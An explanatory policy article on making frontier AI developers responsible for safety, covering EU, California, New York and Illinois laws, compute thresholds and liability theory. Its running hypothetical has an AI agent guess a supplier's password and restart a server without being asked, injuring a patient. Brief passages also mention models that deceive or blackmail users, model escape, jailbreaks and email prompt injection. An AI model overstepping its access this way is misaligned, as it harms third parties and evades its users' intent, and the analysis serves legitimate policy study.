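# Making AI developers responsible for the safety of highly capable models

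## What developer responsibility means and who the parties are

Developer responsibility, in AI policy, is the principle that whoever builds a sufficiently capable AI model must test it, make it safe, pay for that work and be held accountable for the harm it does. The principle concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each turned parts of it into law since 2024, and several members of the US Congress want a federal version. A model usually passes between several parties before it harms anyone, so both "developer" and "responsibility" need to be defined.

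### One model, from training to harm

A hypothetical company in San Francisco trains a model by running a vast number of arithmetic operations over text, images and computer code. This process repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The total number of operations is the training compute, measured in FLOP, and most laws use it to define which models they cover. After the main training run, the company fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, hand-picked set of material so that it follows instructions and refuses certain requests.

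For six weeks, only the company's own staff use the model, mostly to write software. This is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, before or without public release. An outside firm, the evaluator, then tests a copy for dangerous abilities, tries to get past the safeguards, and finds little. After that, the company puts the model on sale.

A second company, the deployer, uses the model to build an agent (a program that takes actions on computers as well as writing answers) for small businesses that can't afford IT staff. The user is one of its customers, a wholesaler who tells the agent to get his stalled order system working by morning. The agent traces the fault to a server that belongs to one of his suppliers, guesses the password and restarts the machine. The same server also carries prescriptions for a group of pharmacies, and a woman goes without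 her heart medicine over the weekend and ends up in hospital. She is the third party. She has no contract with any of the others and may never have heard of the model.

A model is aligned if it pursues the goals and respects the limits that its developer and users intend. The agent did what the wholesaler wanted, but it did so through a break-in that nobody had asked for and that he and both companies would have wanted it to avoid, so this looks like an alignment failure. If the wholesaler had instead ordered the break-in because of a grudge against the supplier, it would have been one person's misuse of an obedient model. The woman in hospital can't tell which of these happened, but the companies might be able to from their logs.

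The case also assumes that the developer kept the weights on its own servers and sold access. It could instead have released them as open weights, which anyone can download, run on their own machines and alter. The developer would then have no practical way to recall the copies. If the second company had downloaded the weights and trained the model further for server work, it would be a downstream modifier as well as a deployer, and it would be much harder to say whose model broke into the supplier's server.

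### How the statutes draw the parties

The frontier AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois share a core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The template deals at length with the model's developer, the first company in the chain, and barely covers anyone else.

New York's version is the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education). In the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote it, a "frontier developer" is a person who has trained a frontier model or initiated its training. "Initiated" presumably catches a company that commissions the work from someone else's engineers. The definition also reaches a company that only intends to use the necessary computing power, so a company can become a frontier developer before its model exists. A government laboratory apparently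 falls outside, since "person" covers individuals, businesses and other nongovernmental organisations. (EU law calls the developer a "provider".)

To qualify, the model must also have broad training data, general output and a wide range of possible tasks, and its training must have taken more than 10^26 operations. California applies the same test and counts later fine-tuning towards the total, according to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). In all three states, the heavier duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

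In New York and under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. That covers both paid services and published weights. It doesn't cover giving a copy to an evaluator, because both states exclude transfers whose primary purpose is developing or evaluating the model. It also doesn't cover the six weeks of staff use, since no third party had access. Both states treat "internal use" as a separate category, so what is ordinarily called "internal deployment" is not deployment under either state's definition.

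The second company and the wholesaler have no duties under these rules. Buying an ordinary AI application doesn't make a business a developer, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. California's SB 1047, a bill that failed in 2024, would have covered more parties, including companies that rent out computing power and even auditors, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes.

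The New York and Illinois laws mostly leave out the woman in hospital as well, because they focus on catastrophic risk, and harm to one patient is far below their threshold. They define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the listed kinds: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

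Both states require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which include loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, with no minimum number of victims. Neither legislature defined "loss of control", so it's hard to say whether the term covers an agent that guesses a password on its user's behalf. That may remain unclear until an attorney general or a court has to decide.

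### Four meanings of "responsible"

Someone who calls the San Francisco company responsible for the woman's injury could mean that it was responsible for doing more safety work than it did, such as testing what the agent does when it encounters a locked server or training the model to leave other people's machines alone.

Responsibility for paying for tests is separate from responsibility for running them. A government could test models and either cover the cost itself or charge the developer.

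Somebody also has to prove that the safety work was done. A developer can publish its own account of its tests, but a sceptical reader will give much more weight to an account that an outsider has checked.

The last responsibility is compensation, which in the invented case means money for the woman in hospital. A legal system can limit this duty to developers that were careless, or impose it however careful they were, which lawyers call strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer could do all the safety work, pay for it, prove it and still owe her money. If no law gives her a claim, the developer could skip all of that and owe her nothing.

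A framework may assign these four things to different parties, as the state laws already do. In New York, the developer does the safety work, and large developers share the running costs of the state office that supervises them, in proportions that the office sets. Proof comes partly from the developers' own published reports and partly from outside evaluation. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), a new centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review the companies' safety frameworks. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what it will then do. In Illinois, large developers will have to hire and pay an independent auditor, but may not tie the fee to the audit's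 result.

These laws don't address compensation. New York's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but that money goes to the state. Neither the New York act nor the Illinois one creates a private right to sue. The woman would have to rely on whatever claims ordinary law already gives her, which the New York State Assembly text expressly preserves. The New York act also leaves a large developer free to argue that some other person or factor was responsible for the harm, which is its best defense. In the invented case there are at least three candidates, including the supplier with the guessable password.

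The legislators seem to have known they were assigning developers only a share of the responsibility. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York copied the sentence almost word for word. "In part" implies that safety also depends on others. The sentence's placement among the findings also limits its effect, since no later section of the New York text turns it into a general duty to take care.

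### From proposals to binding law

The idea went from conference talk to statute in about three years. Its main steps, largely as CSIS dates them, were these:

- 2023: OpenAI argued publicly for licensing powerful frontier models, EU negotiators reworked their draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments met in Britain for the first AI Safety Summit.
- Late 2023: President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used a training-compute threshold, which later US bills took as their pattern.
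- May 2024: Leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul.
- June 2024: The EU enacted the AI Act.
- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047 after strong opposition from industry.
- June 2025: A group of experts whom Newsom had commissioned after the veto recommended transparency and outside evaluation of models.
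- September 2025 to July 2026: California, New York and Illinois enacted the first binding state laws.

The strictest US bills failed, and the ones that mirrored existing industry practice passed. New York's legislators more or less admit this in their findings, where they describe safety frameworks as something the major developers had already adopted voluntarily. Legislation makes the practice compulsory, with penalties for a large developer that misdescribes its framework or doesn't follow it. Requirements for outside verification were the hardest to keep in the bills. California's bill at one stage required independent audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A similar requirement in the first version of New York's bill was also dropped, while Illinois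 kept its own.

### The law in December 2026

| Law | Enacted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on providers of general-purpose models | June 2024 | European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025; final version March 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
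| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start 1 January 2028 |
| US federal statute | None | Bills pending |

As of December 2026, only the EU and California have frontier-model duties in force. New York's are due to follow soon. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register.

Illinois's law takes effect in stages. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the general start date as 1 January 2027, and the statute sets no later date for transparency reports or incident reports. From that day a large developer also needs a disclosure statement on file with the state before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there. The two heaviest duties, the published safety framework and the annual audit, don't apply until 2028. During 2027, a large developer's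 transparency report must therefore summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois doesn't yet require. Companies will probably point to the frameworks they already publish for California.

Michigan and Massachusetts are at an earlier stage, with bills that follow the same pattern. Connecticut has passed a narrower law covering internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers, according to a summary of an article by Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

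There is still no comprehensive federal statute, as Keith (2026) reported on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements, including a June 2026 executive order under which companies may give the government access to models before release. It has also tried to displace the state laws, so far through an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

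The November 2026 elections may change this. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The new members take their seats in January 2027, and any bills the old Congress hasn't passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced. President Trump can still veto bills, and neither majority is close to the two thirds needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sees openings for bipartisan bills but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

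The bill to watch is probably the FRONTIER Act, a House proposal for federal duties on frontier developers. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only state laws that are less strict, and as of 1 December her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues. If her version passed, stricter rules in California, New York and Illinois would stay in force.

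## Why place the duty on the developer

The case for putting safety duties on the developer usually rests on four premises:

- The developer alone holds the weights, the training data and the full test results.
- Training fixes some faults in the model, and a deployer can't repair them.
- Harm to strangers doesn't appear in the developer's accounts, so without a legal duty it will spend too little on preventing that harm.
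- Only a few companies train frontier models, and they can afford the cost.

Supporters conclude that the law should make the developer more responsible for a model's safety than anyone else in the chain. Each of their premises is at least partly true, but some support only a narrower conclusion.

### How well the premises hold up

The premise about information mostly holds. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes developers' testing and safety practices as so opaque that checking a safety claim falls largely to the companies themselves or to evaluators they hire. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy researcher Dean Ball lists seven safety tasks for which he thinks only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility, including checking training data for security vulnerabilities, hardening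 the model against attacks and watching for illicit requests.

The developer's exclusive information is a better argument for disclosure than for a duty to make the model safe, though. The San Francisco company in the earlier example could give its test results to the second company and leave the remaining safety work to it. The second company also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which machines its agent can reach. And a developer that publishes open weights gives up much of its advantage. Ball accepts that such a developer often can no longer monitor use, and that anyone holding the weights can remove the safeguards, frequently with very little computing power.

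The stronger reason to place the duty on the developer is that dangerous tendencies can arise during training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, consider a model that has learned in training to deceive people. Users would generally have little ability to detect the tendency or deal with it. If the model blackmailed or defrauded its own user, a rule addressed to that user would be useless. Some harms could also occur before anyone deploys the model, since it could escape, or thieves could steal it, while the developer was still working on it.

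Still, a deployer that can't repair a model can often contain it. The second company could have blocked its agent from every machine its customer didn't own, which would have protected the pharmacies whatever the model had learned. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that safety is often mainly a property of the systems and processes around a model. The developer may not know how to repair the fault either. In that case, a duty to make the model safe can only require the developer to make a serious effort or withhold the model.

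Economists call harm to strangers an externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction. The wholesaler could have cancelled his subscription if the agent had wrecked his own orders, but the woman in hospital has no subscription to cancel. Her injury is missing from the deployer's accounts as well as the developer's, so this premise supports giving somebody a duty but doesn't settle who. Tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful harm, already shifts some of the cost back to those responsible. Ramakrishnan argues that it will be the main way frontier development is governed for as long as regulation before release stays weak. It works less well against companies too small to pay for the harm they cause.

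Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten frontier firms in the United States, building systems that cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. A regulator can track ten firms much more easily than it can track every business that uses their models. This is an argument about enforcement, since being rich and easy to find doesn't make a company responsible. It will also weaken if Ball is right that any capability that is expensive now will become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year.

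### The cheapest cost avoider

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the Yale law professor Guido Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the least expense. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. The legal site Lawfare gives a similar rationale for American product liability: a producer that expects to pay for injuries will test its product and add safeguards before selling it.

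*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of a steam train that sets fire to crops. If the cheapest way to prevent fires is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily, there is a case for leaving the loss with the farmer. According to a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase, who bears the loss makes no difference to efficiency if the railway and the farmer can bargain freely, because they will agree on the cheapest precaution anyway. But the woman in hospital couldn't have bargained with a developer she had never heard of, so in her case it matters who the law makes pay.

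The developer is the cheapest cost avoider when one change to the model saves everyone else from having to take many precautions. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10,000 businesses run agents built on one model. Training the model to stop at a locked server costs the developer $2 million once. Paying someone at each business to watch the agent costs $5,000 a year, or $50 million a year in total. The LessWrong post makes the same point about user error in general, since a central design change spares every user from having to be constantly careful.

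When a user is malicious, the user is usually better placed than the developer to prevent the harm. A user can simply not commit fraud, while a developer trying to make fraud impossible faces an intelligent opponent who adapts. A deployer can also be better placed because of its expertise. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm using a generic model is far better placed than the model's maker to prevent breaches of securities law, partly because it can have a dedicated compliance team. The legal scholar Kyle Logue is less sure about finance, suggesting in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* that either the developer or the adviser may be able to prevent negligent advice at the lowest cost.

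A deployer also has to be able to act on the responsibility. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) built a theoretical model of who should pay when an AI system produces false output. They found that making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best rule may change as the technology develops. A clinic that can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't monitor the system effectively, so making it liable would only make it pay for someone else's mistake.

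In the case of the guessed password, the cheapest avoider was arguably the supplier, who could have chosen a better password in a minute. For all the weak passwords on the internet taken together, it is probably the developer. The result of Calabresi's test therefore depends on how broadly one defines the accident. The test also identifies only one party, but training the model to leave locked servers alone and restricting which machines it can reach are separate precautions, and it may be worth having both.

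### The original policy case

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., July 2023) set out the policy case for developer duties. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, along with academics and think-tank researchers, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They worried that the next generation of models might have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety, though they didn't think the models then on sale did. They gave three features of frontier models that made ordinary regulation a poor fit.

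Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. Some abilities, such as modular arithmetic and answering questions in Farsi, improved suddenly as models grew, although researchers disputed what this meant. Users kept finding more abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step. A regulator that watches a few sensitive industries might therefore miss the users who discover a dangerous capability.

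Preventing harm after release is also difficult. Users found prompts that got around a model's refusals, and an attacker could hide instructions in an email that made an AI assistant reading it send out its user's private data.

The last feature is proliferation, the spread of a capability beyond the company that built it. Meta offered researchers access to the weights of its LLaMa model in February 2023, and within a week people had posted them on several websites.

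Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules should apply during development, at release and afterwards. They proposed three building blocks:

- a process for writing safety standards, with experts from outside the industry taking part;
- registration, reporting and whistleblower protection, so that regulators can see what developers are doing;
- ways of enforcing the standards, from voluntary certification to fines and, for the riskiest work, licences to deploy a model and possibly to develop one.

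Under the draft standards, a developer would assess a model's risks, let outside experts test the model, and base the release decision on the results. It would also carry out a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months. If it couldn't reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it would keep the model off the market and consider deleting it.

The paper's most contentious idea was the licence, which it hedged heavily. It said that licensing the models of 2023 might be excessive and that rushed rules could lock in bad requirements. That summer, Helen Toner and Timothy Fist, who was one of the paper's 24 authors, ran a series of workshops on the same question. Afterwards, they thought that reporting to government was ready to implement but that licences and compulsory tests were not, partly because nobody had agreed on which tests to run. The later state laws required reporting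 but not licences.

### The case against, with replies

Many critics think lawmakers should regulate uses of AI instead of models. Model-based rules apply to models with certain properties, so the duties fall mostly on developers, while use-based rules apply to what people do with AI. Even Anderljung and colleagues accept that the harmfulness of an output may depend almost entirely on context that the developer can't see. For example, the same fluent paragraph can be useful in a company memo and harmful in a propaganda campaign. Use-based rules would also leave developers free to experiment, and they could cover harms that rules for frontier models miss, such as algorithmic discrimination. Toner and Fist say this harm doesn't come mainly from the most advanced models.

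Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that legislators would have to list the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology in advance, and that they are unlikely to foresee them. They also think use-based rules can be far more burdensome. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill under active consideration until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system making decisions with a material effect on access to things like jobs, loans or healthcare. It defined "decision" so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the post. (They make the employer a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted, but the point holds for a larger one.)

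That example shows how badly a use-based rule can go wrong, though a narrower bill might avoid most of the problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some use-based rules may be justified. They also criticise model-based rules and prefer to regulate companies. The EU AI Act combines use-based and model-based rules, with one set of duties for high-risk uses and another for the most capable general-purpose models.

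Another objection is that the maker of a general-purpose tool, such as a hammer, isn't usually held responsible when someone misuses it. Ball would write some of this into law. Developers could opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises, and in return they would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse.

This is a good argument about misuse, but it doesn't cover a model that breaks into a server without being asked. The comparison with hammers is also weaker for a developer that sells access to a model on its own servers, because the developer can see and refuse requests. Kierans and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators answer for harm caused by third parties if their own security was inadequate. Industry custom doesn't settle the matter either. In a 1932 American case, a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio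 receiver breached the duty of care, even though this was common practice, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

Another concern is that regulation could favour incumbents. A large company can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a start-up, and a licensing requirement could leave today's leaders as the only companies allowed to compete. Regulators may also depend on those companies for expertise and end up serving them, which economists call regulatory capture. Anderljung and colleagues raised both dangers themselves, and a sceptic would add that several of these researchers worked for the incumbents.

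The usual reply is to set the threshold high enough to exempt small developers, as the states do by applying the heavier duties only to developers above a certain revenue. This addresses much of the compliance cost but not regulatory capture. For that, Anderljung and colleagues suggested remedies such as a waiting period before former regulators can work for companies they supervised. The objection applies much more strongly to licences than to a duty to publish test results.

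### What happens when only the deployer has a duty

Lawmakers who accept the case for regulating uses might put a safety requirement on deployers but not on developers. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory to show how this can make products less safe.

Their game has a "generalist", which builds a general-purpose model, and a "specialist", which adapts it for a particular market. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The two companies then agree how to share the revenue. Next, the generalist invests in safety, and the specialist decides how much to add. If either company walks away, both earn nothing.

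In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue rises in proportion to it, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Let *g* be the level the generalist reaches and *s* the final level. With revenue split evenly and all other constants set to 1, the profits are:

- Generalist: *s*/2 − *g*²
- Specialist: *s*/2 − (*s* − *g*)²

Without regulation, the specialist does best by adding 0.25. The generalist can predict this, and its own best investment is also 0.25. The product ends up at 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

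Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The generalist can then invest nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist receives 0.2 in revenue, spends 0.16 on compliance and keeps 0.04, which is still better than walking away. The generalist collects 0.2 at no cost, more than it earned before. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

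With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. With a lower minimum, the generalist earns more by investing as before, and a minimum of 0.5 or higher can't push safety below the unregulated level. The table's first and last rows are worked examples from the paper, and the others follow from its formulas.

| Minimum safety level | Generalist reaches | Final safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
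|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for specialist only | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for specialist only | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for generalist only | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for generalist, 1 for specialist | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict rule for the specialist alone produces a safe product here, but the generalist takes all the profit. A developer could therefore have a selfish reason to favour use-based regulation. When both companies have to meet a minimum standard, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without any rule. An informal agreement couldn't have achieved this, because once the generalist had invested, the specialist would have earned more by cutting back. Regulation makes the agreement binding, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for it.

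Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the game, whenever the two companies share revenue, some weak rule for the specialist will backfire. The effect grows with the generalist's share. They also simulated almost 50,000 games in which the companies invested in performance as well as safety, and found that rules could backfire there too. These results are theoretical and include no data on how companies responded to an actual rule.

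One assumption that matters a great deal for frontier AI is that the specialist can make up for anything the generalist leaves undone. This contradicts the premise that a deployer can't repair some faults. If the specialist couldn't repair a fault that the regulator could measure, a strict rule on the specialist would force it to withdraw. The generalist would then lose its revenue too, so it would have a reason to fix the fault itself. Someone arguing for developer duties therefore can't fully rely on both the backfiring result and the claim that deployers can't repair such faults.

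Customers in the game also pay more for a safer product, so the companies invest in safety even without regulation. Real buyers plausibly pay more for reliability, which they notice, but they are much less likely to pay more to prevent harm to strangers. If they paid nothing extra to protect people like the woman in hospital, the unregulated level of that kind of safety would be zero, so no rule could lower it.

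## Thresholds based on training compute and company size

A duty that falls only on the developers of highly capable models needs a rule for which models qualify. Capability is hard to measure, so legislators have mostly used training compute, which is easier to measure, often together with the company's revenue or spending.

### Why lawmakers count compute

More training compute has generally produced more capable models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, describes scaling laws, the pattern in which a model's errors in predicting text fall at a steady, predictable rate as its developer adds compute and data. Practical abilities follow this pattern less exactly, but the relationship held well enough for companies to bet billions of dollars on it.

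*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert study that followed the SB 1047 veto, points out that a developer can also estimate its training compute while it is drawing up the training budget. Test results are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after release. If a law sets rules for handling training data, a developer has to know before training starts whether the rules apply to it.

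In principle outsiders can check the figure too, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and the data centre's operator can see that. But none of the three state laws requires a developer to publish or file its compute figure. The disclosure statement in the New York State Assembly text covers large developers' names, addresses, owners and contacts. In practice each developer decides for itself whether the law applies. Bommasani and colleagues warn that an earlier AI rule in New York failed in roughly this way: companies decided for themselves whether it covered them, and most did nothing visible to comply.

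### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

A rule of thumb gives the compute of an ordinary training run:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

*C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for those models *N* counts only those parameters.

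For a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens, the formula gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nine times the EU threshold of 10^25 and just under the American threshold of 10^26. The formula is approximate, and if the true figure were 12 per cent higher, the model would exceed the American threshold.

Suppose the developer then uses another 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The total rises to 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold if the law counts that stage. California, New York and Illinois all count it, along with fine-tuning and "other material modifications".

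None of the three specifies whether the operations used to produce the attempts count, or only those used to learn from them. Producing a token takes about 2*N* operations and learning from it about 6*N*, so a developer that discards more than two thirds of the attempts uses more operations to produce attempts than to learn from the ones it keeps. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally covers both, but a developer near the threshold would have a reason to argue that it covers only the learning.

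### Where each rule draws the line

The California figures come from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the statute. The Illinois General Assembly and New York State Assembly texts use the same figures. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms that the signed Illinois act kept the 10^26 threshold. The figures for the federal FRONTIER Act come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, and those for Anthropic's proposal to Congress come from Quartz.

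| Law or proposal | Training compute (FLOP) | Company test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25, as a presumption; the Commission can designate other models | None |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
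| South Korea, AI Basic Act | 10^26 or more, plus further criteria set by the government | None |
| FRONTIER Act, frontier developer | More than 10^26 | None |
| FRONTIER Act, large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | More than 10^26 | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |
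| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 | More than $500 million in AI revenue, or more than $1 billion spent on AI research and development |

The states include the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under common control, and use the preceding calendar year. The period under the FRONTIER Act is the preceding 36 months. South Korea sets its figure in the enforcement decree to its act, which took effect in January 2026.

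The EU's AI Act instead treats training compute as evidence of a model's capabilities. The Act's heavier duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Training compute above 10^25 floating-point operations creates a presumption that a model has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception.

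The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Bommasani and colleagues list the criteria the Commission can consider: the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, time or energy of training, benchmark results, and reach in the European market. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having high reach.

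The EU treats training compute as evidence of a model's capability, while the American states use it to define a frontier model. In California, a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. Caputo expects this difference to shrink in practice. The Commission's AI Office has limited staff and can't evaluate every general-purpose model, so he thinks it will rely on the compute threshold more than the word "presumption" suggests.

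According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act covered developers that had spent more than $5 million on compute for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in aggregate. The rewritten act replaces these spending thresholds with California's revenue test. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research.

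In Congress, a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations is now close to standard. Biden's executive order used it, as did a 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, for a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The latest bill to use it, the FRONTIER Act, is pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. The Trump administration's June 2026 order on voluntary access, however, gives no figure and leaves the choice of models to the director of the National Security Agency, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq.

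### What belongs in the count

The formula covers one training run of one model, but development can involve several runs and models. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher", so the student gains much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost.

Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model above writes 15 trillion tokens of text, and its developer trains a student with 100 billion parameters on them. The student's compute then depends on the accounting:

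- Its own training comes to 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below every line in the table.
- Adding the operations the teacher spent on writing the text gives 2.4 × 10^25, which is over the EU's line.
- Adding the teacher's own training as well gives 1.34 × 10^26, which is over the American one.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its DeepSeek-V3 model. That figure left out the cost of training DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model from which V3 had learned, and the company didn't publish R1's costs. If a law accepted such accounts, developers would have a reason to shift as much of their work as possible into activities the law doesn't count.

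The state laws probably accept them. They count the original run and any later changes "to a preceding foundation model", and a student is arguably a new model rather than an altered version of its teacher. JD Supra, another legal site, notes that New York's original act expressly covered distilled models with a compute cost above $5 million, while California's law had no such clause. The rewritten New York act doesn't have one either. The EU's approach is closer to the second figure in the list, because a recital to the AI Act includes the generation of synthetic data (training data produced by a model) in cumulative training compute.

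Failed experiments raise a similar problem, because a developer may train ten versions of a model and release only the best one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended leaving discarded branches and repeated computations out of the total. Casper and colleagues would count all of it, since the discarded versions helped the developer find the best one. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The Forum represents the companies whose compute would be measured, and one of the three researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules.

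They do make exceptions. A developer wouldn't have to count open models and data sets that it got free from others, because nobody can reliably trace the compute behind them and everybody has access to them anyway. To stop a company from publishing a half-finished model and then building on it "for free", a regulator could still count anything the same developer had released in, say, the previous six months. (Whether such a builder is responsible for the whole model is a separate question about modified models.)

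The other exception is work done only to reduce risks to society, such as testing for national security dangers or training a model to refuse criminal requests. If this work counted towards the threshold, a developer near it could avoid regulation by skipping safety work. But much training makes a model both safer and more useful, and companies will be tempted to label it as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require developers to file itemised accounts, with a justification for each exemption that an auditor can examine.

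The spending test in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts money spent on security and evaluation as "AI-related development expenditures". A company at $990 million could therefore become a large developer by spending another $10 million on tests. This probably matters little at that scale, where chips and salaries make up most of the spending, but a few words in the bill could have avoided the problem.

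### Abilities that training compute misses

A model can also get better by using more compute when it answers. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they take more steps. The 500-billion-parameter model takes about 10^12 operations to produce one token, so an answer with a million tokens of reasoning requires about 10^18. A customer could let the model reason for ten times longer without changing its legal status, because none of that compute is used for training.

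Caputo thinks the EU's phrase about "cumulative" training compute would have to be read very broadly to cover this. He wrote in early 2025, when several leading companies had reportedly been disappointed by their largest pretraining runs. Pretraining is the first and usually the biggest stage of training, and some researchers thought the supply of good text for it was running out. Others disagreed, and models have improved a great deal since. Whoever was right, his legal argument requires only that some of the improvement come from something other than bigger pretraining runs, and some of it plainly has.

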